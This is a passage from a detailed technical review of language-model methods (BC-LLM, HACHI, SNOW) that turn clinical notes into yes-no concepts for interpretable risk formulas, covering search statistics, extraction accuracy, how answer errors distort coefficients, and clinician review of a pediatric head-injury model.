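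The proposal prompt also forbids questions that join two unrelated concepts, questions with no clear yes or no, questions that nearly always get a yes, and questions whose answers would match or be the opposite of an existing question's answers more than 95% of the time. The language model does not always follow these instructions. HACHI uses almost the same rules, yet its final model of brain injury in children includes the question "Has the patient experienced head trauma?", and the answer was yes for 95% of the children.

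### Different patients for proposing and accepting

Each time BC-LLM considers a replacement, it first splits the patients at random into two halves. The keyphrase regression in step 3 uses the outcomes in one half, and the decision in step 6 depends on the other. The reason is easiest to see from the acceptance rule, which comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to calculate directly. The general rule accepts a new question with this probability, or with probability 1 if the ratio is larger than 1:

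[P(new set given the data) × Q(old question)] / [P(old set given the data) × Q(new question)]

P measures how plausible a whole set of questions is, given the observed outcomes. Q is the probability that the language model proposes a particular question. Dividing by Q(new question) prevents questions from dominating the search merely because the language model proposes them often.

If the language model were shown no outcomes when it made its proposals, its preferences would cancel out of the ratio, leaving a comparison of how well the two sets predict the data. That test is sound, but most of the proposals would be irrelevant, and each one requires a pass through the notes. If the model were shown every outcome and the program treated its proposals as correct samples from P, everything in the ratio would cancel, so it would always equal 1 and the program would accept every proposal.

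BC-LLM takes a middle course. The language model gets a summary of one half, which makes its proposals relevant, and the other half can still overrule it. The acceptance probability α becomes

α = min(1, L(new set) / L(old set))

where L is the held-out likelihood. It is the probability that a model with those questions, having learned from the first half, assigns to everything that happened to the patients in the second half. The program averages over plausible values of the coefficients when it calculates L, so the result does not depend on a single estimate of them.

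With 400 held-out patients, the probability of getting all 400 outcomes right is tiny, so it is easier to work with natural logarithms. Say that ln L is −240 for the old set, with the question about obesity, and −242 for a new set with a question about fever. Then

α = e^(−242) / e^(−240) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

and the program makes the switch about one time in seven. If fever were already in the set and obesity were the candidate, the ratio would be e^2, or 7.4, so α would be 1 and the program would always switch. Accepting a slightly worse question now and then is deliberate. It keeps the search from getting stuck, and it means that the time the program spends on each question reflects how well the data support it. If these two questions were the only options, the likelihoods stayed the same and the program proposed both equally often, it would spend about 88% of its time on obesity and 12%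 on fever.

A difference of 2 over 400 patients is 0.005 per patient. With 4,000 held-out patients and the same average disadvantage, the difference would be 20, and α would drop to about two in a billion. More data therefore make the program much less likely to accept a slightly worse question.

In practice, BC-LLM picks one of ten candidates, each with a probability proportional to its held-out likelihood times the probability that the language model gave it. Having several candidates makes the acceptance formula longer, but with a single candidate it reduces to the ratio above.

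### What the convergence theorem promises

The cancellation is exact only if the language model reasons consistently about probabilities, which it doesn't. But Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of patients grows, a sufficiently long run of the program spends nearly all its time on the best set of K questions, even if the language model's probabilities are poor. The best set is the one with the highest expected log-likelihood for new patients from the same population, when each set is given its best possible coefficients. The proof doesn't assume that the logistic formula correctly describes how the outcome arises.

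The proof assumes that the patients are independent draws from one distribution. Repeated admissions of the same patient would violate this, as would a change in how a hospital treats or documents its patients. It also needs several regularity conditions, some of which matter a good deal in practice:

- One set of questions must predict better than every other set by a fixed margin.
- No question in a set may be redundant given the others.
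- Whatever other questions are in place, the best single addition must come from the best set, and the language model must have at least some minimum chance of proposing it.

The last condition can easily fail. Suppose the best set has separate questions about smoking and drug use, and the current set has neither. The best single addition might then be a broad question about substance use, which isn't in the best set. The first condition excludes ties, so it fails whenever two wordings get the same answers from every note. The program would then probably switch between the tied wordings, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case.

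The theorem also defines the "best" set of questions by prediction alone. If anesthesiologists write longer assessments of patients they are worried about, the best set could include a question about whether the note is long. The theorem also doesn't require the language model's answers to be correct, so the best set can include a question that the model regularly misreads if the resulting answers happen to predict the outcome. A proof that the search converges is therefore not evidence that clinicians will find the questions meaningful.

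### How much the search costs

The number of queries is proportional to n·T·K, where n is the number of notes, K is the number of questions, and T is the number of times the program goes through all K questions. Feng and colleagues usually set both T and K to about 5, which makes about 25 attempted replacements. With 800 notes, that takes about 20,000 queries, plus the pass that extracts the keyphrases. Answering 1,000 fixed questions one at a time for each note would take 800,000.

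This comparison somewhat overstates BC-LLM's savings, because each of its queries contains about ten questions. In this example, it tries up to 250 candidate questions and needs 200,000 answers, so it reduces the number of queries by a factor of 40 but the number of answers by only a factor of four. A researcher with a fixed list could also put ten questions in each query, and a list of 250 would then cost about as much as the search. But the search bases its later questions on what the earlier ones left unexplained.

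Five passes is very few for this type of algorithm, which statisticians normally run for thousands of steps. BC-LLM partly compensates with a greedy first pass that always takes the best candidate. It keeps the last 20 models as its final collection, and consecutive models differ by at most one question. With K = 6, the program revisits each place in the set only three or four times over those 20 steps, so if a question appears in 30% of the models, that figure is a crude estimate. The researchers suggest around ten passes for users who care how certain the questions are, and fewer for users who only want predictions.

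### Can it find questions that are known to be right?

Nobody knows the correct questions for a real outcome, so Feng and colleagues created an artificial outcome. They took the chief complaint and social history sections of 7,043 notes from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the hospital database MIMIC-III, and generated a yes-or-no outcome from five facts about each patient. They chose the coefficients, which determine the odds ratios.

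| What the note mentions or implies | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 4 | 55 |
| Retired | 4 | 55 |
| Alcohol use, present or past | 4 | 55 |
| Smoking, present or past | −4 | 0.02 |
| Recreational drug use, present or past | 5 | 148 |

The outcome had no medical meaning, and smoking protected against it, so medical knowledge did not help the language model (GPT-4o-mini). Each search method was trained on 100, 200, 400 or 800 notes and tested on 500 others. BC-LLM chose six questions, one more than necessary. The comparison methods included one-shot brainstorming from the keyphrases, error-driven addition, and an oracle, which was a regression given the five true questions from the start.

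BC-LLM predicted the outcome better than the other methods and recovered more of the true questions. Its lead grew with the number of notes, and with 400 notes it predicted as well as the oracle. According to the researchers, the error-driven method fell behind because it used only a few misclassified notes at a time and could not revise its earlier choices.

This is good evidence that the search works when the signal is strong, but clinical signals are usually much weaker. The largest coefficient in the kidney model, for example, is 1.05, an odds ratio of 2.9. Real outcomes also depend on things no note records, whereas the simulated outcome depended on five facts that belong in a social history, plus chance. When Feng and colleagues tried BC-LLM on a real outcome, hospital readmission, its AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.59 for both brainstorming and error-driven addition, with overlapping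 margins of error.

"Recovered" also has a loose meaning here. The researchers counted a learned question as a match if its answers had a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 with the answers to a true question, and they checked by hand that the matched pairs were closely related. If half of all patients have ever smoked and a quarter smoke now, the correlation between "ever smoked" and "smokes now" is 0.58. One would therefore count as a match for the other, although the answers differ for a quarter of the patients.

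### A spread over near-identical questions

Even with 800 notes, BC-LLM's final collection of models contained many variants of the question about smoking, a result Feng and colleagues call "both expected and desired". The variants received nearly the same answers, so the data strongly supported including some question about smoking but did not show which wording was best.

Suppose that five variants of a question about smoking each appear in a fifth of the models (the numbers are invented). A reader who looks them up one by one would conclude that the evidence for each is weak, although every model has a question about smoking. Someone who sees only one model might instead take "Does the note mention the patient having quit smoking?" as evidence that quitting in particular matters. The differences between variants matter to a doctor, who can treat smoking in a current smoker but not in a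 past one. When the data cannot separate the variants, someone has to choose the wording for other reasons, such as clarity.

The spread covers only questions that the language model proposed. A good question that it never proposed has a share of zero, and the output does not distinguish it from a proposed question that the data did not support.

### The same search on bird photographs

The researchers also tested the method on real labels, but with photographs instead of notes. They divided the 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used into 37 families and had each method find concepts that separate the species within a family. They did not tell the language model that the labels were species. The table gives the average share of photographs that each method classified correctly, with two different language models proposing and answering the questions.

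| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| One-shot brainstorming from keyphrases | 0.640 | 0.583 |
| Error-driven addition | 0.538 | 0.640 |

BC-LLM came first both times, but each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07, so its lead over the runner-up is uncertain in both comparisons. The other two methods swapped places when the language model changed, which is a reason not to conclude too much from any single comparison of search methods, including the simulation with the notes. Keyphrases seem to help even without a search, since a list of 370 concepts that a language model suggested without keyphrases reached only 0.555.

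With GPT-4o-mini, BC-LLM also did slightly better than a model that used 312 attributes annotated by people, which scored 0.658. This suggests that a search can do at least as well as a long expert list on this task.

### HACHI's greedy version

HACHI keeps most of this loop and drops the statistics. It splits the notes into a training set and a validation set, then goes through the questions in order. For each question, it finds the keyphrases that add most to the other questions, prompts the language model for candidate replacements, and has the model answer each candidate for every note. It then fits one logistic regression per candidate on the training set. The best candidate replaces the current question only if it gives a higher AUC on the validation set.

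Computer scientists call this greedy hill-climbing, because each step must improve the model. It is easier to explain to a clinical team than an acceptance probability, and it produces one model instead of BC-LLM's collection. But it can miss a better combination of questions. In the example with substance use, the search might keep the broad question because neither smoking nor drug use beats it alone, even though the two together would. Also, when dozens of candidates are compared on the same validation patients, the winner's AUC will tend to be a little too high, because the selection favors lucky results. The kidney model shows no sign of serious inflation, with an AUC of 0.73 in internal validation and 0.76 on the later patients.

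Feng and colleagues ran the loop for ten iterations and found that more iterations did not noticeably improve the validation AUC. If an iteration means one attempted replacement, each of the ten kidney questions had only one chance of being replaced, so the initial list probably matters a lot.

Since both the splits and the language model's proposals involve chance, the team ran the procedure several times in parallel with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a computer's random choices). A question that turns up in every run is a safer choice than one that turns up once. This check is easy to run and understand, but the share of runs in which a question appears doesn't have the probabilistic meaning that BC-LLM aims for. All the runs also use the same patients, prompts and language model, so if the prompts lead the model away from an important topic, every run will miss it.

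In the first round of the kidney study, the prompts asked only about characteristics of the patient, and the ten questions that HACHI found had an AUC of 0.60, well below the 0.70 of the brainstormed list. The AUC rose to 0.70 in the second round, after the team told the language model to consider the operation as well and made other changes to the prompts. At least with those first prompts, automatic search by itself was worse than brainstorming a list once, and much of HACHI's eventual advantage came from people who noticed what was missing.

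### Agents that imitate the doctors

BC-LLM and HACHI look for questions that predict the outcome. SNOW, the system of language-model agents in Wang and colleagues' prostate cancer study, imitates how doctors define features. Separate agents propose features, extract their values from the notes, check the results and combine them into summaries. A penalized logistic regression then weights the features together with basic data such as age.

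Most of SNOW's features are numbers rather than answers to yes-no questions. For each of 14 regions of the prostate, SNOW recorded two grades of how abnormal the cancer looked under the microscope, the sum of the grades, the percentage of the sample that was tumor, and whether there was any cancer, which makes 70 columns. Another 11 columns describe the patient as a whole, such as the highest grade in any region and whether both sides have cancer. A clinician can understand each column, but a formula with 81 overlapping columns is much harder to read than one with ten questions.

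These features had an AUC of 0.761, close to the doctors' 0.771. The team also tried 14 ways of turning the notes into word counts or embeddings, but none improved on the basic data's AUC of 0.691. They suspect that the small number of patients made such long lists of numbers hard to use.

Eleven recurrences among 147 patients can't establish much. An AUC compares every patient who had a recurrence with every patient who didn't, which makes 11 × 136 = 1,496 pairs. The difference of 0.010 between the doctors' features and SNOW's amounts to about 15 of these pairs, so it would disappear if one patient with a recurrence moved up past 15 of the 136 patients without one. If one patient with a recurrence fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would drop by 0.09, more than the gap between SNOW and the basic data.

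With 11 recurrences, an AUC of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.94, using a standard approximation. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise than this interval suggests, but the study still can't show that the two sets of features are equally good, or firmly show that either beats the basic data. The team divided the patients into three parts for testing, so each part averaged fewer than four recurrences.

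In a later version of the study, the top two swap places, with SNOW scoring 0.767 and the doctors' features 0.762. The study still covers 147 patients, so the swap mainly confirms that the difference was too small to interpret. SNOW took 12 hours to produce its features and needed five hours of clinician oversight. The reported reduction in expert effort is about 48-fold, which implies roughly 240 hours for the manual version.

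The later version adds a much larger test, on 2,084 patients from MIMIC-IV with a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood. Without tuning for the new task, SNOW's features predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.851 and death within a year with an AUC of 0.763, better than basic data or embeddings. This is stronger evidence that the agents can find useful features in notes. But there were too many patients for doctors to extract features by hand, so the only comparison between the agents' features and the doctors' is still the one with 11 recurrences.

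## How accurately does a language model answer the questions?

The regression uses the language model's answers as data, whether they are right or wrong. If the model answers yes to chronic kidney disease for a patient with healthy kidneys, the regression counts him as having the disease, and the coefficient that a clinician later reads for chronic kidney disease describes a group that includes a patient without it. How much this matters depends on how often the answers are wrong, for which questions, and for which patients.

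### What goes into the prompt

Kashyap and colleagues published the full prompt from their dementia study, which explains when GPT-4 should answer yes, uncertain or no. For a statement such as "The patient exhibits optic atrophy" (damage to the nerve between the eye and the brain), the answer is yes only if the note explicitly mentions the finding. It is uncertain if the note only hints at it, for example by describing poor sight and a bone fragment near the optic nerve, and no otherwise. GPT-4 must also copy out the sentences that support a yes or an uncertain. Including a definition of each finding in the prompt barely changed how often GPT-4 matched the team's own annotations, which was 86% of the time with the definition and 85% without it.

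Each call covered one statement, so GPT-4 read every note 254 times. The 1.9 million answers took more than 50 days and cost about $240,000 at June 2024 prices. Putting several questions into each call would avoid most of the rereading. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) asked GPT-5.2 about 17 neurological features in a single call per note. Neither study compared one question per call with several on the same notes, so we can't tell from them whether a long list of questions makes the answers less accurate.

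Kashyap and colleagues cut the cost with a filter instead. A program turned each sentence of the notes and each statement into an embedding, and GPT-4 judged a note only if one of its sentences was close enough to the statement. Otherwise the answer was automatically no. With the best cutoff, GPT-4 judged only 3% of the note-statement pairs, the cost fell by 97% to about $7,200, and accuracy stayed at 86%. Simpler rules for choosing the notes gave accuracies between 71% and 82%. The saving is more certain than the unchanged accuracy, because the team picked the cutoff that did best on its annotated sample, which covered only ten of the 254 statements.

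Long notes are less of a problem than they were for CHiLL, which used only the first four chunks of each note. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about breast-clinic patients, whose records were up to 27,000 tokens long. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 96.4% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest quarter. The accuracy of a model adapted to Finnish fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded its input limit.

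### When the note is silent

The answers to "Does the patient have chest pain?" and "Does the note mention the patient having chest pain?" differ in the last row of these invented notes, even though the questions look the same.

| What the note contains | Does the patient have chest pain? | Does the note mention the patient having chest pain? |
|---|---|---|
| "Chest pain since Monday" | Yes | Yes |
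| "Denies chest pain" | No | No |
| Nothing about chest pain | Unknown | No |

The last row is the usual case for many symptoms. In the notes on respiratory infections from *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, family doctors left out chest pain for 85% of the patients and confusion for 97%. Perhaps the doctor didn't ask, or asked and didn't write down the answer. When a note doesn't mention chest pain, a language model that has to say whether the patient had it can only guess.

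The question about the note has a correct answer in all three rows, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the answer depends partly on what the doctor did. A doctor who suspects heart trouble will probably ask about chest pain and record the reply, so the coefficient reflects the doctor's suspicion as well as the pain.

Language models often infer an answer when the record doesn't state one. *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* describes a case in which a model was asked whether a patient had been confined to bed for more than 72 hours. The record did not describe the patient's activity, but the model answered yes because the record mentioned a raised limb and a dressing after surgery.

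Allowing a third answer, "not documented", removes the need to guess, but the model must then distinguish it from "no", which can introduce new disagreement. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) wrote three prompts to extract the same 17 facts from hospital discharge summaries, each with the options "yes", "no" and "not documented". Median agreement between the prompts' answers was just under 0.7 for both a small and a large version of GPT-5.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented". The answers had mostly matched on whether a finding was present and differed on whether the note recorded it as absent or didn't mention it.

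That is reassuring for a formula with yes-no inputs, where "no" and "not documented" both become 0. But a patient whose doctor checked for confusion and found none then looks the same as one whose doctor never checked. A regression can distinguish the two by using two inputs per question, one for "yes" and one for "not documented", but this doubles the number of coefficients to read. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), which tests language models at reading notes for clinical risk scores, recommends keeping "no" and "not documented" separate throughout and assuming the higher-risk category when nobody can supply the missing fact.

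Doctors also write down things they are unsure of. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) sorts diagnostic statements into five levels, which include clear absence, "probable", "possible", and conditions the writer mentions only as something to test for or rule out. Clinicians often mark the last kind with a bare question mark. If the prompt doesn't specify whether "probable pneumonia" counts as a yes, the language model may count it as a yes in one note and a no in another.

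### Forty-six models and 380 notes

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 language models on yes-no questions about 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health and 200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital. For each note, the models were asked whether the patient had each of 29 conditions, such as hypertension and drug abuse, with one condition per prompt. A medical student had labeled the admission notes and a radiology resident the discharge notes, both supervised by a senior radiologist.

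The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that get a yes. F1 is an average of the two that is low if either is low.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 75.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 76.7% | 68.5% | 72.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 78.8% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
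| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.6% | 83.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 15.1% | 100.0% | 26.3% |

The smallest model in the table found every case by answering yes to practically everything, so its precision of 15.1% is the share of all note-condition pairs for which the correct answer was yes. From that share we can calculate that GPT-4o gave a wrong yes for about 3% of the pairs where the condition was absent, and that about 92% of all its answers were right. Its accuracy is much higher than its F1 of 70.7% because most of the correct answers were no, and a program that always answered no would be right 85% of the time. When few patients have a condition, high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a yes can be trusted.

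F1 scores varied widely between conditions. The Claude and GPT models scored about 93% on hypertension and made no errors on HIV infection, although only 12 patients had it. They scored about 77% on drug abuse, with wide margins of error (about 51% to 90%) because there were only nine cases. The Llama and Qwen models averaged 12% and 18% on drug abuse, but those averages include many small and old models.

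Some of the errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. No two people labeled the same note independently, so Mukherjee and colleagues could not measure how often annotators would have disagreed. According to the labels, one of the 180 NIH patients had anemia from blood loss, compared with 53 of the 200 in Boston. The patients, the types of notes and the annotator all differed between the two groups, so the figures can't show how much each contributed to the gap. The prompt also gave the models no instructions for handling a condition that the patient used to have.

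### Do newer models do better?

The study appeared in November 2026, but all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most from 2024 or earlier. Hier and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 suggests that recall, at least, has improved. On 100 notes about patients with multiple sclerosis, GPT-5.2 averaged 73% precision and 92% recall over the 17 features. Pooling all the answers, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, gives about 76% and 92%. GPT-4o's precision was similar, but it missed more than a third of the true cases.

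Hier and colleagues then reviewed the 83 yes answers that the reference labels counted as wrong. They judged that 45 were probably right and that the human annotators had missed the evidence. In another 16, GPT-5.2 missed a negation, such as answering yes to ataxia (poor coordination) when the note read "No ataxia". In 12, it inferred too much, for example a psychiatric symptom because the patient was on a therapist's waiting list. In the rest, it answered yes based on a past condition or a drug that suggested a symptom.

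Counting the 45 as correct would raise the pooled precision to 89%. This is probably too generous, since the reviewers saw GPT-5.2's evidence and did not review the 22 cases it missed. Still, GPT-5.2 differed from the reference on 6% of all answers, while the two human annotators, a student and a senior neurologist, differed from each other on nearly 10%.

*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, less favorable test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Haiku 3.5 filled in a heart-procedure registry from the raw records of 25 patients. On 41 questions about whether a condition was present, the average accuracy was 95%. Two trained people agreed with each other on about 98% of all the registry's questions.

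The two tests used different notes, questions and prompts from Mukherjee and colleagues, so they show only roughly how far the older figures still apply. A recall of around 65% looks out of date for a strong model, but the wide spread between questions still seems to hold.

### Which questions are hard?

In the registry, the language model was 100% accurate on diabetes and hypertension, which clinicians usually write down by name. It was 68% accurate on a history of heart attack, because some records contained only the patient's own account or an ambiguous heart tracing. It was 56% accurate on "cardiovascular instability", and clinicians differ on where instability begins. Accuracy averaged 77% on questions that called for clinical interpretation and 62% on questions about when something happened, though there were only four questions about timing.

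A yes-no question can be hard to answer when it depends on the order of events. One question about the Finnish records was whether a patient had received drug treatment before her surgery. To answer it, a model has to find two events in a long record and determine which came first. Accuracy on this question ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models, although many of these models did well overall.

Matheson and colleagues doubt that the hard questions are hard because they lack clear answers, since the two people agreed so often. But they acknowledge that they recorded only the overall agreement, which the many easy questions raise. Hier and colleagues counted agreement separately for each feature in the multiple sclerosis notes. The annotators agreed on tremor in 98 of 100 notes, but on weakness in only 79. When two careful readers disagree that often, some of the language model's "errors"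 are disagreements about what the word means.

The dementia study shows a similar spread in accuracy, though its samples were very small. Kashyap and colleagues checked ten of their statements on about 20 notes each. GPT-4's accuracy was 50% for forgetfulness, 79% for difficulty answering questions, and 100% for both substance dependence and loss of libido. Doctors often state whether a patient drinks or smokes, but forgetfulness has to be inferred. GPT-4 inferred it because one patient was disoriented and another didn't know her home medications. The annotators had marked both cases uncertain.

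With only 20 notes, a model with a perfect score could have a true accuracy as low as about 83%, and a model that scores 50% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Loss of libido may also be an easy test, because discharge summaries seldom mention libido and a model that always answers no will usually be right. One reference answer looks doubtful. The annotators marked delirium as present in a patient who didn't know the year, but the note says her family considered this normal for her. Delirium is a sudden change from a person's usual state, so GPT-4's answer of no was arguably better.

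By these standards, the kidney model's question about chronic kidney disease should be fairly easy, since it names a diagnosis. Its question about major or high-risk surgery requires deciding what counts as major or high-risk, so the answers are likely to be less accurate and the question's coefficient of 0.91 harder to interpret.

### What wrong answers do to a coefficient

Suppose 13% of surgical patients have a condition, and the language model answers yes for 70% of the patients who have it and no for 97% of those who don't. These invented figures are close to GPT-4o's results. Among 1,000 patients, 130 have the condition, and the model answers yes for 91 of them and no for 39. Of the 870 who don't have it, about 26 get a yes and 844 get a no. A yes is right in 91 of 117 cases, or 78%, and a no is right in 844 of 883, or 96%.

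Suppose the true risk of kidney injury is 20% with the condition and 10% without it. Of the patients with a yes answer, 78% have the condition and 22% don't, so their observed risk is 17.8%. Some patients with a no answer also have the condition, so their observed risk is 10.4%. The observed difference is therefore about 7 percentage points, while the true difference is 10.

If the errors have nothing to do with the outcome, the shrinkage has a simple formula:

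observed difference = true difference × (share of yeses that are right + share of noes that are right − 1)

Here the factor is 0.777 + 0.956 − 1 = 0.733. A reader would underestimate the condition's importance but wouldn't mistake a harmful condition for a protective one.

If the errors depend on the outcome, that assurance no longer holds. Doctors may document a condition more thoroughly in patients who go on to have complications, perhaps because those patients already seemed sicker. Suppose the language model finds the condition in 90% of the affected patients who later develop kidney injury, but in only 65% of those who don't. Overall, it still finds 70%. The table compares the three cases for a formula that uses only this question. The differences are calculated before rounding.

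| Answers | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Difference | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 0.81 |
| Errors unrelated to the outcome | 17.8% | 10.4% | 7.3 points | 0.62 |
| Condition found more often when the outcome follows | 22.2% | 9.9% | 12.4 points | 0.96 |

The condition now looks more important than it is. Errors of this kind can even make a condition with no effect appear to raise the risk. Suppose the true risk is 10% for everyone, and the language model gives a wrong yes to 10% of the unaffected patients who develop kidney injury and to 2.2% of those who don't. The observed risk is then 15.2% after a yes and 9.3% after a no. In all of these examples with errors, the overall recall is 70% and 97% of the patients without the condition get a no, so an accuracy report with only those two numbers would be the same for each.

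In a formula with several questions, errors in the answers to one question also affect the coefficients of the others. If the language model often misses kidney disease, the coefficient for a diabetes question may include part of the effect of kidney disease, because many patients have both.

The formula may still predict well, because the regression fits its coefficients to the same kind of flawed answers that it will receive later. But those coefficients are wrong for more accurate answers. If a doctor answers the question herself and is nearly always right, her yes should have a coefficient of 0.81, but the formula gives it 0.62. The same mismatch occurs when a user corrects an answer.

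### Ways to find and reduce the errors

The most direct way to measure the language model's accuracy is for people to annotate a sample of the notes and compare their answers with the model's. The sample has to be large to estimate recall precisely. Among 100 random notes, a condition with 13% prevalence appears in about 13. If the model finds nine of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 42% to 87%. The worked example also gives a reason to compare the model's error rates for patients with and without the outcome, which requires even more notes.

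The human answers need checking too. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a review of routine data on radiotherapy patients found that staff had entered about 7.5% of the values incorrectly. An audit that treated such data as correct would count many human errors as the language model's.

Expert labels for a small sample can also help correct the rest of the answers. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) took expert labels for as little as 1% of a set of images and used a statistical method to extend them to other images with similar embeddings. The resulting concept values were more accurate than those from a vision-language model alone. The method should in principle work on text, but they tested it only on images.

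Asking the model to support each "yes" with a quotation takes little extra work, and a program can check whether the quoted passage occurs in the note, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. This check catches invented evidence but not misreadings. For example, a model could answer "yes" to a question about ataxia and quote "No ataxia" from the note. The check also misses wrong "no" answers, because they come without a quotation.

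Matheson and colleagues told the language models to decline to answer when unsure, but the models declined only 1% of the time, and rarely even on questions they often got wrong.

Rewording a question and running it again gives a less direct sign of a model's uncertainty. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) reworded their prompts and counted how many answers changed. The model tended to be more confident in the answers that stayed the same, but the correlation was weak (0.2). A reviewer can reasonably start with the answers that change, but the others may still be wrong, since a model can misread the same phrase in the same way every time.

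Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, account for doubt about the concept labels when training the model. A language model lists concepts for each class of image, such as a bird species, and an object detector searches the images for them and gives each detection a confidence score. The method keeps only detections that score above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff on separate calibration images, with a mathematical guarantee that, for new images from the same source, three measures of the quality of the kept concepts will meet chosen targets on average. For concepts with too few reliable examples, it pastes patches showing the concept into other training images. On bird photographs, the method reached 75.5% accuracy, against 74.4% for the best earlier method tested.

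The guarantee is narrower than "uncertainty-aware" suggests, because the three measures assess only whether the kept concepts fit the class, cover its typical features and differ from one another. None of them compares a concept value with a human's answer. All three improve as the method keeps more concepts, so the targets limit how many concepts it can discard but not how many are wrong. The tests used only images, and there is no obvious way to add a symptom to a clinical note without making the note inconsistent.

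For clinical notes, a simpler way to preserve the language model's uncertainty is to use soft answers, which are probabilities instead of yes or no. This works only if the probabilities the model states are well calibrated, and Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that calibration differed considerably between models with similar accuracy. A separate problem is that soft answers can carry information that the question doesn't express.

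### When the prompt or the model changes

If a hospital switches language models after fitting a formula, the predicted risks can change. In Mukherjee and colleagues' results, Qwen 2 72B had a recall of 68.5%, while its successor, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a recall of 58.4% and somewhat higher precision. Based on these figures, the newer model would have given about a fifth fewer yes answers for the same notes. A formula fitted to the older model's answers would then predict lower risks on average for the same patients if most of its coefficients were positive.

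Murin compared the effects of changing the model and rewording the prompt. When GPT-5.4 chose the main reason for admission from 47 options, switching between its small and large versions changed the choice for close to half of the notes, and rewording the prompt changed it for about one in eight. These shares overstate how often answers to concept questions would change, because a choice among 47 options is much less stable than a yes or no. Even so, a change of model probably deserves at least as much testing as a change of prompt.

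Sensitivity to the prompt also depends on the model. In one of Kolbeinsson and colleagues' yes-no tasks, rewording changed 8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, 25% of GPT-OSS-20B's and 31% of Llama-4 Maverick's. The team then searched for prompts that were both accurate and stable. For Llama-4 Maverick, this reduced the share of changed answers to under 4%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 53%, not much better than guessing. Each test used only 50 examples, but stability is a poor goal by itself, because a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable.

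*Natural language processing-driven knowledge graphs for transformative public health intelligence* recommends recording the prompt and model versions with every extraction. If either changes, it is safer to annotate the old notes again and refit the bottleneck model's coefficients.

### Do the errors fall equally on all patients?

There is little evidence on whether accuracy differs between groups of patients. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models, conditions and note lengths, and Hier and colleagues compared features, but neither study reports separate error rates for men and women, for ethnic groups or for patients who don't speak the doctor's language. The 25 patients in the registry test would be too few for such a comparison. The article on knowledge graphs calls for validation by demographic group and warns that notes about complex patients can contain stigmatizing language and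 subjective judgments, which a language model would turn into data.

Errors could plausibly be more common for some groups of patients even if the language model reads every note equally well. For example, a doctor who works without an interpreter may take a shorter history and record fewer conditions. In the kidney model, wrongly answering no for chronic kidney disease lowers the log-odds by 1.05, so the patient's predicted odds are about a third of what they should be. If this happens more often in one group, the formula will underestimate that group's risk, and the coefficients won't reveal the problem because they are the same for every patient.

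## What problems do clinicians find when they review the questions?

A question can be the wrong one to ask even if a language model answers it correctly for every patient, because the answers may reflect doctors' writing habits or a test result that won't be available when the prediction is needed. Such faults often raise the AUC, so a search that selects questions by AUC tends to keep the faulty ones, and someone has to find them by reading the questions. Feng and colleagues describe such a review in detail in their HACHI study of brain injury in children.

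### The notes and the reviewers

When a child arrives at an emergency department after a blow to the head, a doctor has to decide whether to order a CT scan. A missed brain injury is dangerous, but the radiation from a scan can cause cancer. PECARN, the usual rule for this decision, misses few injuries but leads to scans for many uninjured children. The team wanted a better rule of about the same length and chose five concept questions.

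The data came from 400 children with a diagnosis of traumatic brain injury and 400 controls, seen between 2014 and 2024 at two campuses of one children's hospital, in Oakland and at Mission Bay in San Francisco. The team gave the language model triage notes, nursing notes, and the history and physical examination from the doctors' notes. If a child had a CT scan, the team included triage and nursing notes only if they were timestamped before the scan, to keep its results out.

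The reviewers were a pediatric emergency doctor, a data analyst and three data scientists. After each run of the search, a web page showed them the five questions with their coefficients, the language model's answers for each note, the children for whom the model's predictions were wrong, and the AUC on held-out patients. Over four rounds, they changed the prompts, the patients included, the rule for accepting a question, and the weight of each patient in the regression.

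| Round | Questions and coefficients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness 2.70; brain bleed 1.74; neurological event 1.58; note mentions a Glasgow Coma Scale score 1.23; seizure-free 1.10 | 0.92, or 0.88 after removing unsuitable patients |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness 3.46; normal coma score and at least 2 years old 1.50; convulsions 1.04; altered mental state 0.82; intact cranial nerves −0.65 | 0.90 |
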